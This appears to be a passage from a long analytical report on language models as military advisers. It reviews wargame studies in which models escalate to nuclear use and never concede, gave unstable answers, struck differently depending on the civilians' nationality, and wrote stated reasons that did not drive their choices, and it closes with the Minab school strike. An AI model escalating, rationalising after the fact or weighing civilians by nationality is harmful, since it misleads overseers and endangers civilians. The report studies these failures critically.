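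Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a related procedure for organisations whose software follows written rules too literally. Applied to the siege, it would go roughly as follows:

1. State a judgement and where it applies. In this war, a garrison whose officers send their families away will leave within a week.
2. Describe a case in which it held, such as the river port.
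3. Describe a real case in which it failed. At another fort, the families left and the garrison fought on for a month.
4. Look for the smallest difference that explains the failure. The officers at that fort were expecting a relief force.
5. Turn the difference into a question for the next case ("Do these officers expect relief?") and decide who can answer it.
6. Afterwards, check whether the result fits the rule, changes a threshold or calls for a new variable.

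The failure has to come from experience. Adding that the rule may not hold if the families stay would only restate the rule in reverse, but the real case involved relief forces, which the rule had not mentioned. The procedure also gives people a specific task, such as asking the interpreter whether the officers expect relief. Li and Zhao point out that an instruction to pass "complex cases" to a human, by contrast, leaves complexity undefined.

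The procedure's weak point is the search for the smallest difference. Any two sieges differ in dozens of ways, and Li and Zhao accept that choosing among the possible explanations takes an expert. The result is the expert's theory of the failure, which may be wrong. People also keep quiet about failures if they will be named in the record. Li and Zhao offer the procedure for others to implement and test, so it is promising but unproven. A language model could conduct either kind of interview by picking comparisons from the officer's own reports and asking follow-up questions. The swapping test could then show whether the interview had missed something.

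A model could instead learn from the officer's past decisions, as Goldberg's equations learned from his clinicians', but people can make the same decision for different reasons. Ellison and Shepherd (2025) make this point about players in wargames in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*. If one officer advises waiting because she expects a surrender, and another because the artillery has not arrived, a model trained on their advice could not tell them apart until the artillery came. Asking each officer what would change her mind would reveal the difference immediately.

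### Grading against written criteria

Armies also grade written work, and an instructor might check whether a student's plan identifies what would make the commander call off the attack. A language model can apply a criterion like that to hundreds of plans in an afternoon. Its grades are useful if they match those of experts who graded the same plans without seeing the model's grades.

The simple percentage of matching grades can flatter a grader. If experts pass 80 per cent of plans, a program that passes everything agrees with them 80 per cent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

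$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of grades that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each grader awards each grade. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the program that passes everything gets 0.

Experts do not agree perfectly with each other. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had two specialists separately read 40 courses of action that language models had proposed in their own words, and match each to the closest of the study's standard options. The published counts imply that the specialists agreed in 32 of the 40 cases on whether the proposal matched the model's usual choice, a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. A software grader that agreed with either specialist that often would do as well as the other specialist, and it would be odd to require much more.

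Researchers who use models as graders do not always make this comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label the arguments in every explanation that the six models gave for their choices, for example as deterrence or humanitarian protection. People who knew the simulations then reviewed a subset of the labels. Solopova and colleagues call this a qualitative check. It is weaker than having people label the same explanations blind and measuring the agreement. Some models also wrote much longer explanations than others, which gave the grader more arguments to find.

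A high kappa would not guarantee that the agreement lasts, because it comes from plans written for a human reader. Once officers know that a program grades their plans, they will learn which phrases raise their scores, much as unit commanders in Vietnam learned what raised their body counts.

### Copying a decision-maker's values

Grading requires some agreement about what a good answer is, but in triage, where medics decide whom to treat first, experienced people can disagree without any of them being mistaken. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the In the Moment programme to develop tools for such emergencies. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) cites it as an example of a narrow decision tool. One approach to such disagreement is to let the user choose whose values the tool should follow.

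For a language model to follow a user's values, researchers have to describe those values in a form the model can use. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of triage scenarios labelled with six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, utilitarianism and moral desert (the idea that a patient's conduct should affect their treatment). Each attribute can be high or low. The user picks a target, such as "high moral desert", and a written prompt explains it to the model. The model scores a point each time it picks the answer closest to the target.

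Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, give an example in which a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the model treated him first because of his injuries. When the prompt asked for high moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit". Average scores across the six attributes rose in the same way:

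| Model | Score with no target | Score with the target in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 74.1% |

If the researchers scored each scenario once for the high target and once for the low one, a model that ignored the target would give the same answer both times and score 50 per cent. The 50 per cent in the middle column therefore does not mean that the models had poor values. The scores also seem to rest on few answers. The fairness figures are all multiples of one twelfth, so a single answer may have moved them by eight points. The models are small or ageing, and newer ones may well follow such prompts better.

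A perfect score would show that a model can act on a described value. To copy a particular commander, the staff would first have to find out his values, presumably by having him answer similar scenarios, and six attributes may not be enough to describe him. Writing the descriptions also involves choices. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which uses the same six attributes, defines high fairness as impartiality, but describes low fairness in terms of priorities that suit military medicine and that many medics would consider fair.

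A tool that faithfully copies a person's judgement might also recommend something unlawful. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. Suppose a commander would treat his own soldier before a more badly hurt enemy who shot that soldier. He is giving weight to moral desert, as in the thief example, and a tool that matched his judgement perfectly would help him break the Convention.

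### Advice in a simulated crisis

Most of the recent evidence about language models as military advisers comes from invented crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between fictional nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but two larger studies from 2026 show how far newer models repeat the result.

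For Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only their descriptions, without numbers to show which was more severe. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

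| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column contains three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's built-in chance of accidents escalated a lesser strike. A forum post mocked the coverage with the headline *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. Commentators disagree about what happened in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for threats, while others use it for tactical strikes. Both may be right, since the table implies that 32 of the 42 sides used tactical weapons.

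No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing badly, although eight of the options ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

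Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2 per cent of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent.

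GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap in results. The unit of counting explains part of it. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games. That is still far below 64 per cent, so the game itself probably made a difference.

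League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the objective given to the models may have caused the escalation in Payne's game. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and were surprised that the models found ways out of it. The models still avoided war when one side was given extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was also given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version prove little. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so the menu could explain the escalation instead. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the menu and the objective.

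Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to their training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or stopping a nuclear war once it has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible, but on its own it would not explain why the same kind of model tries to de-escalate until somebody gives it an objective.

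Users may be able to make a language model's advice less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising results from two measures that need little expertise, though it tested them on one small model without safety training. If users can do this, whoever sets up the tool partly determines how aggressive its advice is, and the commander should know what that person chose.

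### When the same question gets a different answer

Someone who asks a tool a question only once cannot tell how stable its answer is. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to an identical question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. As a rough guide, a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give that answer five times running in about 44 per cent of cases. For about one question in four, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The instability that Rivera and colleagues saw in 2024 therefore persisted in the models Jensen and colleagues tested.

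Shrivastava and colleagues had earlier found that rewording a crisis prompt could also change a model's decisions. Jensen and colleagues made a stronger change, telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. When the possible strike was strategic, this raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models. The order of the options made little difference in these scenarios.

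The country the models advised affected the rate more than the added sentences did. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues are right not to call this bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

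That defence is harder to make for *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test that Fitoussi (2026) published on his own website. In the test, an enemy battery is about to kill 1,000 of the player's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation, since the model also struck in 26 runs when they were Russian. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, two models from the same company. A headquarters could therefore test one version thoroughly, install the next, and not know whether the results still applied.

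### Models and human players

None of this shows that models escalate more than people do. Payne's models played only against one another, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. A 2024 experiment with national-security experts found that models could be more aggressive, but it also used old models.

In a newer study, Solopova and colleagues compared six models with student groups at American universities who had played four simulations on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models got the same briefings and lists of actions as the students. Their choices matched the students' between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each list had three to six actions, so random guessing would have matched between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, depending on how many lists were short. In the second round, Mistral,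 at 16 per cent, did no better than guessing, while Gemini and ChatGPT, at 33 per cent, may have done a little better. The students had heard and discussed the first round's results before they chose again, which may explain some of the drop.

The students were not experts, so a model that differed from them was not necessarily wrong. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude shifted the most, and the students were in the middle.

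Panda and Reddie argue that such comparisons miss the point of wargames, which is to study how people decide. On this view, a game between models provides data about models. League and Dawson agree but want those data, because software will soon be advising the people who decide. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game that focused on people, in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and military representatives responded to a Russian drilling platform off Svalbard while ChatGPT played Russia. Panda and Reddie would also use models to draft scenarios and to search transcripts for moments when a player's stated reasons didn't match the decision.

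### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The same mismatch can occur in a language model, which produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. Reasons it writes after a recommendation cannot have influenced that recommendation, so some tools, including ALIGN, can make the model write its reasoning before its choice. Even then, the reasoning may not have affected the choice. The file may have inclined the model towards an attack from the start, and the reasoning may only have made that choice look justified.

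*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) shows that language models' stated trust can differ from their choices. The models tested rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they had to bet on which would make the better prediction, most favoured the algorithm, although each was the stronger predictor in half of the trials. An officer who asked such a tool whether it gave due weight to her views would therefore learn little about how it used them.

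The crisis studies contain similar cases. The explanations that Solopova and colleagues collected emphasised stability and cooperation even as the chosen actions became harsher. These explanations weren't necessarily insincere, since governments often impose sanctions in the name of stability. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote in its private notes that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but this caution had no visible effect on its choice that turn, which was to threaten a strategic nuclear strike.

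In the opinion piece *From aye, aye to AI*, Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal, concludes that a model's written reasoning is best seen as rationalisation after the fact. That is too sweeping as a general rule, but it is a sensible assumption until somebody has tested the tool. People's explanations deserve the same suspicion, since experts such as the neonatal nurses often cannot explain their judgements.

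The staff can test a software tool's explanation by rerunning the case with one fact changed, which they can't do as cleanly with an officer because she would remember her first answer. Suppose the tool advises waiting, and its stated reason is that the garrison has only five days of ammunition. The staff can change five days to fifty and leave everything else the same. If the tool still advises waiting, whatever reason it now gives, the ammunition was not the basis of its advice. The staff can also change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the nationality of the civilians, to see whether that affects the advice.

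### Judgement, or only its wording

There is a strong case that language models now handle much of what people used to call qualitative. They read remarks, interviews and doctrine without anyone encoding them first. A sentence describing a value can often change which patient they treat. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points on a scale of up to 1,000. The models' descriptions of one another's habits also largely matched how they played. Language-model systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on public questions. It is therefore wrong to argue that software can never deal with a factor because it comes in words rather than numbers.

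Harvey makes the opposing case by comparing a language model with doctrine. An officer can find out who wrote a doctrinal manual, who approved it and which campaigns it drew on. A model's recommendation has no such history, and a fabricated one may sound just as authoritative. The officer also has to work out how doctrine applies, but can approve a model's finished answer without understanding it.

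Some of this is easy to fix. A tool can cite the patrol report that mentions the pay dispute so that its user can read it. Harvey himself thinks a well-designed assistant could improve judgement by setting out assumptions and making its user defend her plan. His claim that a model merely produces probable words is less helpful, because we can't judge whether advice is good from how the text was produced.

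League and Dawson provide better evidence for his worry. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The moves looked like strategy but came from history books. A model that writes "this garrison is probably bluffing" may likewise be repeating what people usually write about similar garrisons. The officer has watched the garrison's commander for a year, and if she has watched him well, the same sentence from her rests on what she saw. A commander who receives this advice cannot tell from the words alone what it is based on, so he has to ask what was in the tool's file and whether a different file would have changed its advice.

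### Checking a plan that has no known right answer

Nobody can mark a plan for the siege as correct, and even its outcome would not settle the matter, because good plans sometimes fail. Ellison and Shepherd make this point about decisions in wargames, where dice may decide the result. But some properties of good advice don't depend on knowing the answer. Several of the checks below come from Jensen and colleagues, who recommend them for exactly this situation:

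| Change to the question | What to expect from sound advice |
|---|---|
| None: ask again, many times | The same plan, unless the choice really is close |
| Put the options in a different order, or rephrase a sentence | The same plan |
| Change a country's name | A different plan only if the staff can name a relevant difference |
| Allow "none of the above" | Few new proposals, if the original options were adequate |
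| Change the fact that the explanation calls decisive | A different plan |
| Remove the deadline or the stated objective | A difference that the staff can explain and accept |

It is easy to forget to check how a model answers when "none of the above" is an option. Jensen and colleagues' arms-control questions originally offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When they added "none of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A commander who saw only the original results would have thought the models were divided over whether to cooperate, and would have missed how often they would propose conditions.

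Advice can pass these checks and still be bad. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often. A tool that recommended attacking at dawn regardless of what the file contained would pass half the checks in the table. The staff therefore also has to check the parts of a plan that have right answers, such as distances, fuel and whether a cited report exists. It can score the plan's forecasts once the outcomes are known.

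Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would go further and keep any wargame that relies on language models out of planning and policy until it has an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that it is safe for that use. Until then, he would use these games only to look for faults in the models. One danger he identifies is that a model may both choose a side's moves and decide their results, so that the game's outcomes reflect the model's own tendencies. Older tools seldom meet anything close to this standard. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated, and commanders use them anyway. But a language model's output can read like a colleague's advice, whereas a campaign model's tables are recognisable as the output of a model. Probasco and colleagues therefore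 worry that users of products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" will ask for help with tasks on which nobody has tested them.

Running the same model again will not reveal a bias that appears in every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The staff needs a comparison from outside the model, and for a siege the most practical source is its own officers. Each officer could write down a plan, the reasons for it and what would change their mind before anyone opens the tool, because officers who have already read its answer can't provide an independent comparison. Where the tool and the officers differ, the commander can use each answer to look for facts missing from the other.

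## Where human assessment has to remain

A commander who has compared his officers' plans with the tool's still has to choose one, though it isn't obvious that the choice should be his. If the tool's plans are better on the whole, his involvement could lead to more deaths. People defend his involvement by arguing that he knows things the tool doesn't, that he has authority over the values at stake, or that someone has to answer for the result. Supplying knowledge, deciding between values and answering for the result are different jobs, and different people may do them.

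### What the person is there to do

The brigade's interpreter noticed that the garrison's officers had sent their families away. If the tool doesn't have that fact, her job is to supply it, ideally before the tool makes its recommendation. She can do this without having a veto or even knowing what the brigade is deciding. The test for expertise can check whether people like her add information. If the staff starts logging such movements, or the tool receives drone video of the road, this reason for involving her may disappear.

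Authority over values is different because greater accuracy doesn't confer it. Here the person's job is to set the trade-off, and much of that can happen in advance. Suppose a government thinks that destroying a civilian building by mistake is 99 times as bad as leaving a military one standing. If *p* is the probability that a building is military, *L* the loss from a mistaken strike and *G* the loss from leaving a military building alone, a strike makes sense only when

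$$p > \frac{L}{L+G} = \frac{99}{100}$$

Software can apply this threshold to any number of buildings. But the minister who approves it ought to see what it implies. If 1,000 targets only just pass, about ten of them will be civilian buildings, and a minister who is comfortable with "99 per cent sure" may not be comfortable with that. Since experts disagree widely about acceptable civilian harm, it matters a good deal who sets the number. (The threshold also doesn't replace the legal duty to check a target when checking is feasible.)

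Someone who has to answer for a military strike needs the power to refuse it. If an officer had no time to read the file, couldn't see the evidence, or would have lost her job for saying no, her approval only gives investigators someone to name, and it makes little sense to blame her.

A person can sometimes answer for the use of a weapon without approving every strike. A warship captain who switches on an automatic missile defence can answer for that decision, even though the system selects each missile to shoot at. He knows roughly what it will do, and there is little else at sea for it to hit. It would be much harder to answer for switching on a system that selects buildings in a town.

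An organisation can test whether an officer who has the power to refuse a tool's recommendations catches its mistakes. Suppose the tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations and she has approved the last 300. The chance that all 300 were right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she has very probably approved a mistake. In exercises, staff could also slip in target files with a known flaw and count how many she refuses.

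People often use evidence about one of these grounds to settle another. A trial showing that a tool predicts better than the commander weakens the claim that he has extra information. It doesn't show that the tool's developers should decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable, or that nobody has to answer for them. Requiring an officer to press "approve" also doesn't add any information she lacks.

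### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay draw a related distinction by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or how long a bridge will take to repair. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means determining what the possible outcomes are worth.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) use an argument from economics to explain why machine learning increases the need for human judgement. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter, because they eat the two together. Similarly, as machine learning lets organisations make predictions for less money, they will make more of them, and somebody has to decide what each one is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that good data also becomes more valuable, and that both good data and clear judgement may be lacking in war.

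What happens next depends on whether people can specify the judgement in advance. If they can, one decision at the top can govern thousands of cases, and power moves towards the people who write the instructions. If they can't, someone has to judge each case as it comes up, often a junior soldier far from headquarters. Combining this with the quality of the data gives four types of task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
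|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor. A machine programmed to hit the enemy's barracks and leave schools alone may still hit a school if its data don't show which building is which. This risk is easy to overlook because nobody in a headquarters disputes the goal, so the task looks ready for automation.

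Language-model systems have improved since 2022 and now nearly match the best human forecasters on public questions, so a shortage of similar past cases is no longer a good reason to assume that a person will predict better. But where data are sparse because the enemy is hiding something, a better model may produce a guess that is better presented but no more accurate.

Some judgements are difficult because they are hard to put into a rule, and others because people disagree about them. Software has made progress on the first kind. In 2020 it would have been difficult to program an instruction such as "spare anyone who is plainly trying to surrender", but a language model can at least try to apply the sentence as written. Its reliability still has to be tested. Software cannot make the same progress on the second kind, because people still have to decide whose values a model should follow.

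I am also less sure than Goldfarb and Lindsay that cheaper prediction makes people in general more important. In an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that prediction and judgement complement each other as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex environments, the effect depends heavily on whether better predictions allow decisions to be automated. If a general can write instructions that software follows across a thousand strikes, those instructions matter a great deal, but far fewer people have a say in any one strike.

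In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a later essay about the organisations that use the software, Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to also adopt more institutionalised processes, because automated decision systems need them. The unintended consequences Lindsay lists include administrative complexity that nobody can manage. This may be the more useful warning, because a database can be wrong for years without anyone having made a difficult judgement.

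### Trusting a plan before anyone has tried it

If the commander does rely on the tool, he needs a reason to trust it, which is usually its record. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College Press monograph, Pfaff (2026) calls this approach reliabilist and argues that it fails for plans.

Pfaff describes four indicators that designers use to show reliability: whether the model is correct and gives accurate results, whether it copes with varied conditions, how often it has succeeded and failed, and what experts think of its assumptions. These work reasonably well for software that labels images, because somebody can look at a picture labelled "tank" and check. A staff can't check a plan that way. Even the outcome doesn't show whether the plan was sound, since good plans can fail and, as he points out, a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. A system may also face situations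 unlike those in which it built its record.

The commander's own experience is a poor substitute, since it may lead him to reject a good plan for being unfamiliar. Pfaff's example is the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War, in which General Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines behind and manoeuvred between two enemy forces, against the accepted principles of the time. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see the possibilities Grant saw. The campaign succeeded, though Pfaff concedes that it may have been a gamble made under political pressure.

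Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it *fits* the environment in which it has to work. He compares this to biology. A mosquito has very limited powers of thought, but it can sense what it needs to survive. He divides fit into three kinds:

| Kind of fit | What it concerns | Measures include |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The picture of the battlefield | Accuracy at a useful level of detail; modest demands on power and bandwidth; capacity to take in new kinds of data; detection of anomalies; clear display of uncertainty; whether the staff understand more as a result |
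| Inferential | The explanations built on that picture | Plausibility; consistency with other knowledge; relevance to the present situation; value in guiding action |
| Adaptive | The decisions, and what happens after them | Quality of the decisions; how well the system learns from their results |

Some of these are easy to calculate. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the *F1 score*, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real anomalies that the system catches. If *TP* is the number of correct alarms, *FP* the number of false ones and *FN* the number of anomalies missed, then

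$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The imaginary software that monitored 100 units for signs of collapse correctly flagged four, missed one, and raised an average of 9.5 false alarms. Its F1 score is therefore 8/18.5, or 0.43 out of 1. F1 gives equal weight to a missed collapse and a false alarm, but a commander may consider one worse than the other.

To assess inferential fit, people would list competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is going on, and score how much each one explains or contradicts the evidence. In Pfaff's opening example, software detects armoured vehicles spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The staff suspects a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and has the software search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. This is close to the Analysis of Competing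 Hypotheses that intelligence services already teach, except that software helps collect and check the evidence.

Pfaff is right that past successes don't prove that the next plan is sound. But he overstates the contrast between plans and pictures. A staff can still score the forecasts within a plan, and a tool with a poor record on them deserves less trust with the plan as a whole. Pfaff doesn't dismiss records entirely either, since he calls them insufficient "on their own".

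His adaptive measures also bring back the problem he started with. He treats output that led to good decisions as clear evidence that the system fitted its environment, and says that a full assessment is possible only after someone has carried out the decision. But if a plan can't be judged by its result, the system's fit can't easily be judged that way either. "Fit" could become a name for whatever made things turn out well, as Dupuy's factor for the quality of troops did.

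Pfaff also borrows *cognitive resonance* from Putnoki and Orosz, who define it as the match between a system's recommendations and the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, scored from 0 to 1. A tool that recommended whatever the commander already favoured would score close to 1. He warns that relying on experience can reinforce people's biases, and this measure seems likely to do the same. The monograph offers a good list of things to inspect before trusting a tool, but nobody has yet shown that systems with better fit produce better plans.

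### Whether people improve the decisions

Keeping a person in the decision for her information only makes sense if she and the tool together do better than the tool alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores:

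| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 (could be luck) |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

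If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means that a person with AI would outscore a person alone about 67 per cent of the time. An effect of −0.23 means that a person with AI would outscore the better performer about 44 per cent of the time. Picking the better of two performers after seeing their scores slightly overstates that performer's ability, because luck may have raised the score, but this is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

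In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, as armed forces say happens with their own tools. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the value of combining the two depended greatly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When they classified pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

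The override rule gives the same result. A review is either fake or genuine, so every time people override the AI, they either correct an error or introduce one. For the combined accuracy to fall from 73 to 69 per cent, they must have introduced four more errors than they corrected in every hundred decisions. If they overrode the AI 20 times in every hundred, they were right 8 times and wrong 12.

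Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference on average, which counts against relying on explanations to make human oversight work. Dividing the job in advance, so that the AI handles only the parts it is clearly better at, might do more. But only three of the experiments tried this, and their results, although positive on average, could be due to chance.

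The −0.23 is not a reason for a headquarters to remove the commander. If the law or his government requires him to decide, the relevant comparison is between deciding with the tool and deciding without it, and there the tool helped considerably. The experiments also didn't examine who should set the values or answer for mistakes. Most were done before language models were in wide use, and they cover tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone. Few of them probably involved anyone like an intelligence officer with a year's private knowledge of her enemy.

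People can lose accuracy by trusting a tool too much as well as too little. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, some students did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring.

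Evidence from security settings is thinner. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an identification experiment in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make officers too trusting of AI. But the participants were members of the public, and an officer who may have to explain a strike to investigators could behave quite differently.

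Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI do not lie in the technology itself. Ideally, it says, handing technical detail to AI would leave people more time for matters such as complying with the law. Whether they get that time depends on their superiors, who may prefer to use it for more strikes.

Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues for the claim that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose a tool makes five mistakes in 100 cases and an alert officer catches four, leaving one. A better version makes only two, but the officer has relaxed and catches one in five, so an average of 1.6 remain, more than before. If the next version makes one mistake in 200 cases, it will beat both, even if she catches nothing. The warning therefore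 applies to a tool that is reliable enough for people to relax but still makes enough mistakes to need their attention.

### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put human review under unusual pressure. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a March *Washington Post* report that the military used Maven to generate and rank targets.

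Nobody has published the number of people who reviewed those targets. Suppose there were ten teams, working without a break and each taking one target at a time. The average time for a target would be

$$\frac{10 \times 24 \times 60}{1000} = 14.4 \text{ minutes}$$

With fifty teams it would be 72 minutes. Neither figure measures what happened. Armed forces prepare many targets long before a war, so a team might have spent days on a file in January and a minute confirming it in February. The drawback of preparing early is that the site may have changed since.

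The teams also might not spend the average time on every target. If ten teams spent five minutes on each of 900 routine targets, they would have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible if they know which targets are doubtful, but a school that the database lists as a military building would look routine and get only five minutes.

Software may not ease the pressure if headquarters use it to save staff. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University report on the fire support element of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. This is more efficient, but it leaves fewer people to notice details such as a playground at a building.

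Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helped personnel get through vast amounts of information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI. Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, since a person can hold the final authority but have little means of exercising it.

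### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, 123 children were killed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

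The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express, satellite images had shown changes to the site for almost a decade. The school had a playground and its own entrances, and walls separated it from the compound. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of this as early as 2019, but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

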